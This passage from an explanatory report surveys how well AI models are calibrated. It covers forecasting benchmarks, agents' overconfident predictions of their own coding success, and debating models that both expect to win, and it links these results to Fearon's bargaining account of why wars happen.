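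The models with the lowest hallucination rates include both strong models and a very small one. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, two of Google's strongest models, each have a rate of 4%. The next lowest rate is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that can't know most of the answers and presumably declines many questions.

Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate comes with fewer right answers. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Carbon gave so few wrong answers that it would have beaten that score if it had got more than about two thirds of the questions right. A user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would do better with Fable 5.2. If wrong answers are much more harmful, as they might be when checking a drug dose, Carbon could be the better choice.

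## Are AI systems calibrated about future events and their own chances of success?

In Fearon's account, whether two sides fight depends on each side's forecast of what a fight would bring. A model can be calibrated on exam questions because its training text contained many similar questions with their answers. But nobody knew the outcome of next year's battle when the model was trained, so the model has to estimate the odds from causes and precedents.

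An agent that estimates its chance of success also has to judge its own abilities, and it could misjudge them even if it is excellent at forecasting elections.

### Level with expert forecasters on accuracy

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on their forecasts of future events and compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that superforecasters led every model in autumn 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 after adjustment for question difficulty. GPT-4.5 was the best model.

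By summer 2026 several systems appeared to have caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the difference between superforecasters and the top system, from the company Cassi AI. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind are between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute could not detect a difference in these comparisons, but this does not show that there is none. Cassi's system is a pipeline that breaks a question into parts, searches for news, and combines forecasts from several models.

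The human forecasts date from 2024, so people and machines answered different questions, and the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also objects that many questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement, and that with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute concedes that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time.

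The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by giving its professional forecasters and the AI bots the same questions in the same season. On a yes/no question, its head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these scores for the team of the ten best bots:

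| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means a difference of about 0.25%, which is well within chance variation (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

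### Calibration is a separate matter

The Metaculus and Brier scores are proper, so poor calibration worsens them, but they don't show how much of a score comes from calibration. For the Brier score, a standard formula separates the parts. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, let $w_k$ be the share of forecasts at probability $p_k$, $y_k$ the share of those events that happened, and $\bar y$ the share of all events that happened. Then

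$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (p_k - y_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k w_k (y_k - \bar y)^2 \;+\; \bar y(1 - \bar y).$$

The first term is the calibration error. The second, called resolution, is larger when the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and it lowers the score. The third depends only on the questions. A forecaster who always forecasts the overall rate at which the events occur is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so its score equals the third term.

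That constant forecast is hard for a model to beat without search. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket and no search access. On the half that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the constant forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1, and Sonnet 4.6 was no better than Sonnet 4.5, even though Sonnet 4.6's training data ran to January 2026 and could have covered some of the events. Size did help among the weaker Qwen2.5 models, where the Brier score was 0.234 with 7 billion parameters and 0.210 with 32 billion, but even the larger model did not significantly beat the constant forecast.

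Newer models do better when they can search. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) posed 287 yes/no questions as of 1 July 2026. The agents could search a news archive and web pages from before that date, but not prediction-market sites. The Brier scores in the table are converted from the index the study reports.

| Model | Brier, no search | Brier, with search | ECE, with search |
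|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 | 0.058 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3.6 (35 billion) | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.139 |

ECE here measures the gap between the stated probability of "yes" and how often "yes" happened. GPT-6 Astra's ECE is about as low as a test of this size can show. By a rough calculation, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance if its 287 forecasts were spread evenly over the ten bins.

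Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly as accurate as Astra, but its ECE was almost twice as high. The calibration term in the formula is at least the square of the ECE, which is about 0.012 for Opus and 0.003 for Astra. The difference between these squares is as large as the gap between the two Brier scores, so better calibration could account for all of Astra's lead.

On 54 questions that also traded on Polymarket, the leading agents did about as well as the market price, even though they couldn't see it. Wang and colleagues also report that the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50% on about a quarter of all questions. A calibrated forecaster can have a similar record. If it gives every event a 70% chance, it does worse than a 50% forecast on the 30% of events that don't happen. A more worrying result for forecasting conflict is that search hardly helped on geopolitical questions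 and sometimes made forecasts worse. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because news coverage of open disputes consists largely of commentary and competing predictions.

### A benchmark that probably overstates the problem

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) found much worse calibration on KalshiBench, 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227 and an ECE of 0.120. The other four models had Brier scores from 0.339 to 0.433 and ECEs from 0.284 to 0.395. Since 40% of the questions resolved "yes", a constant forecast of 40% would have had a Brier score of 0.24, better than all four. GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, came last on both measures, and Nel concludes that reasoning harms calibration.

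The prompt may have caused much of this calibration error. It asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once. If it had followed the instruction, it would have answered "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, but 65% of its answers were right. It must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in "no". On that reading, its average confidence was 80%, about 15 points too high, which is much less overconfident than an ECE of 0.395 suggests. Opus 4.5 gave figures below 50% on 177 questions, so it seems to have followed the instruction, and this may explain part of its lead over the other models.

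*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found nearly the opposite on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark built on prediction markets. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.22, against 0.187 for the market, yet every model selected for the comparison was better calibrated than the market, whose ECE was 0.069. The formula above implies that a model with better calibration but a worse Brier score than the market must have lower resolution, meaning its probabilities are less informative.

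Training on questions with known outcomes can also improve the calibration of forecasts. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used reinforcement learning on about 2,100 forecasting questions to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that searches for evidence. The model's ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of the much larger models it was compared with, including Claude Opus 4.5. The model submitted forecasts on 79% of the questions before training and nearly all of them afterwards, so the two ECEs cover slightly different sets of questions.

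Accuracy has therefore clearly improved since 2025, at least for systems that can search. It is much less clear whether calibration has also improved, because the studies that report ECE used different questions and gave systems different access to evidence.

### Forecasting other people's contests

Sports forecasts are closer to Fearon's problem, since they concern which of two opponents will win. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models search the web before each of the tournament's 104 matches and give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Their Brier score adds the squared errors for the three outcomes, so giving each outcome one third would score 0.667. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.4705, and the betting market scored 0.4688. The models mostly reproduced the market's probabilities,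 with correlations of at least 0.97.

All four models were underconfident. Each model's favoured result happened more often than its stated probability implied, and the ECEs ranged from 0.068 to 0.116. The underconfidence may have been luck, because favourites also did somewhat better than the betting odds implied, and chance alone can produce an ECE of about 0.08 in 104 matches. But there was no sign that the models overestimated the stronger side's chances.

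The chance of winning a war is a conditional forecast, about what would happen if the two sides fought. Unlike a match, a war may not take place, and whether it does can depend on the forecasts themselves. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) judges that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional ones among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are also hard to learn from, because if the two sides settle, nobody finds out who would have won, and there is no outcome to score or train on.

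### Agents' forecasts of their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can predict their own success. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real software. A second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt. Before the work began, it could read the task and the code but not run anything. During the work, it saw the steps so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished change but could not test it.

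| Model | Actual success | Predicted, 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Before the work, Gemini's average prediction was 99%. GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.5 were less overconfident before the work than after it.

In the middle columns, confidence fell about as much on tasks that went on to succeed as on those that failed, so the drop was almost no help in predicting which tasks would fail. Confidence then rose again once the change was complete. Opus 4.5 estimated a 17% chance of success with a quarter of the steps left and 61% when it reviewed the result.

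All three models were slightly better at separating successes from failures before the work than after it. Their AUROCs, in the order of the table, were 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 before and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after. None of these differences is significant with only 100 tasks, but surprisingly, seeing the finished work didn't help. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution draws attention away from how hard the task was. In one case the agent predicted a 45% chance of success beforehand, citing the risk that it wouldn't find the name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy patch it predicted 82%, but the patch failed.

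Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2-Codex became less confident by about the same amount whether the attempt had failed (12 points) or succeeded (11 points). Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, which would mean it got better at telling the two apart if the difference held up in a larger sample (p = 0.09).

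Some of this overconfidence may reflect the difficulty of the tasks, since models also tend to be overconfident on hard exam questions. But Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found overconfidence on easier tasks too. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most models' predictions were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, as measured by AUROC. More capable models were generally neither less overconfident nor better at making this distinction. The exception was the Claude family, in which stronger models were less overconfident and tended to have higher AUROC.

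In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract gained a dollar if its program worked and lost a dollar if it didn't. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models could see how their earlier contracts had turned out.

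GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious, soon accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. It had not become better at picking the right contracts, and it still predicted success more than half the time. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models made roughly rational choices given the chances of success they stated, but those chances were too high, so the models earned less than they could have. Fearon's overconfident states go to war for a similar reason, because they act sensibly on chances that are too high.

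The third experiment followed ten models through longer programming tasks and asked for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas the separate agent that watched Opus 4.5 became more doubtful. The studies used different models and tasks, but the role of the model making the estimate may also matter. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues told a separate agent to look for signs of confusion. Reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting their success. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the results don't show how well the strongest current agents would do.

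### Debates that both sides expect to win

A contest with one winner is a good test of models' beliefs about winning, because the two sides' chances must add up to 1. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates between ten models on six policy questions. After each of three speeches, the debaters privately stated their chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100. The researchers then repeated the experiment with models debating copies of themselves, and again after telling them their chance was exactly 50%.

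| Opponent | Average confidence, first speech | Last speech | Sum of both sides' chances at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 1.67 |
| A copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | 1.50 |
| A copy, told 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 1.14 |

The rise in the models' confidence is as much evidence of miscalibration as its level. A calibrated debater can gain or lose confidence during a debate, but it can't gain confidence on average, because a predictable rise would mean that its first estimate was too low. These models became more confident of winning after reading their opponents' arguments, even when they were told that the opponent was a copy of the same model.

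In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with at least 75% confidence, which Prasad and Nguyen call a logical impossibility. That goes too far. Each debater had written its own latest speech but not yet seen its opponent's, so the two had different evidence, and calibrated forecasters with different evidence can disagree about a single debate. The averages are safe from this objection. If both sides are calibrated, each side's average confidence equals its share of wins, so over many debates

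$$\mathbb{E}[p_A + p_B] = P(A \text{ wins}) + P(B \text{ wins}) = 1.$$

An average of 1.67 therefore shows overconfidence whatever each side knew. In the kind of dispute Fearon describes, a deal would exist only if the two sides' combined cost of fighting were at least two thirds of what was at stake.

Larger models and reasoning models were no less overconfident than the others. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, putting their chances of winning at 65% on average. It is uncertain how far the result extends beyond debating. The models were instructed to argue for one side, nothing depended on their bets, and the strongest of them dates from early 2025. Still, the results suggest that models are too cautious about other people's contests, as in the World Cup forecasts, and too optimistic about their own contests and programs. No single experiment has tested the same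 models on both, so differences between the models or the tasks could also explain the contrast.

### How two calibrated sides can both be too hopeful

Even if training removed all this overconfidence, two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning a fight could still add up to more than 1. Suppose A's chance of beating B is 0.8 in half of all disputes and 0.2 in the other half. A knows which kind of dispute it is in, but B doesn't, so B always puts its own chance at 0.5.

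| A's true chance | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Both A and B are perfectly calibrated. A wins 80% of the disputes in which it gives itself a 0.8 chance and 20% of those in which it gives itself 0.2. B always gives itself 0.5 and wins 50% overall, with 20% in the half of disputes where A gives itself 0.8 and 80% in the other half. Their two forecasts add up to 1 on average, as calibration requires, but to 1.3 in half of the disputes.

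Whether this leads to war depends on the cost of fighting. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 dollars, as in Fearon's example. If a fight costs each side 20 dollars, a strong A expects to get 60 dollars from fighting and B expects 30, so they can still agree on a division. If a fight costs each side only 10 dollars, A expects 70 and B expects 40, and no division gives both sides that much.

B could do better by learning from A's response. At the lower cost, B will offer A up to 60 dollars. A weak A would accept, because it expects only 10 dollars from a fight, but a strong A would refuse. If A refuses, B should conclude that A is strong and lower its own estimate to 0.2. B then expects only 10 dollars from fighting, so any division that gives A between 70 and 90 dollars is acceptable to both.

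The World Cup experiment provides a little evidence on whether models draw this kind of inference. A betting market's odds summarise what other people are willing to stake, and the models could also place bets with virtual money. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the market in every forecast but bet against its favourite 58% of the time, losing 24% of the money it staked on those bets. ChatGPT and Gemini also lost money betting against the favourite, while Grok made money on the five occasions it did so. Favourites did unusually well in that tournament, so the losses may be partly bad luck.

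Drawing the inference isn't enough if A knows that B will draw it. A weak A could refuse as well, hoping to pass for a strong one. Suppose A makes a single demand, which B must either accept or fight over. A weak A that admits its weakness can get 30 dollars, because B expects 70 from fighting it. A strong A can demand 90. If B always accepted the demand for 90, every weak A would make it too. To remove the temptation, B has to fight at least three quarters of the time when it hears that demand, so that a bluff earns a weak A no more than

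$$0.25 \times 90 + 0.75 \times 10 = 30 \text{ dollars}.$$

This policy costs B nothing, since B gets 10 dollars against a strong A whether it accepts or fights. But A is strong in half of all disputes, so the two sides go to war in at least three disputes out of eight. Different bargaining rules would give different numbers. Neither side makes an error of judgement in this example, so better calibration could not prevent these wars. If A could prove its strength, B would know its own chance was 0.2, and both would prefer to settle.
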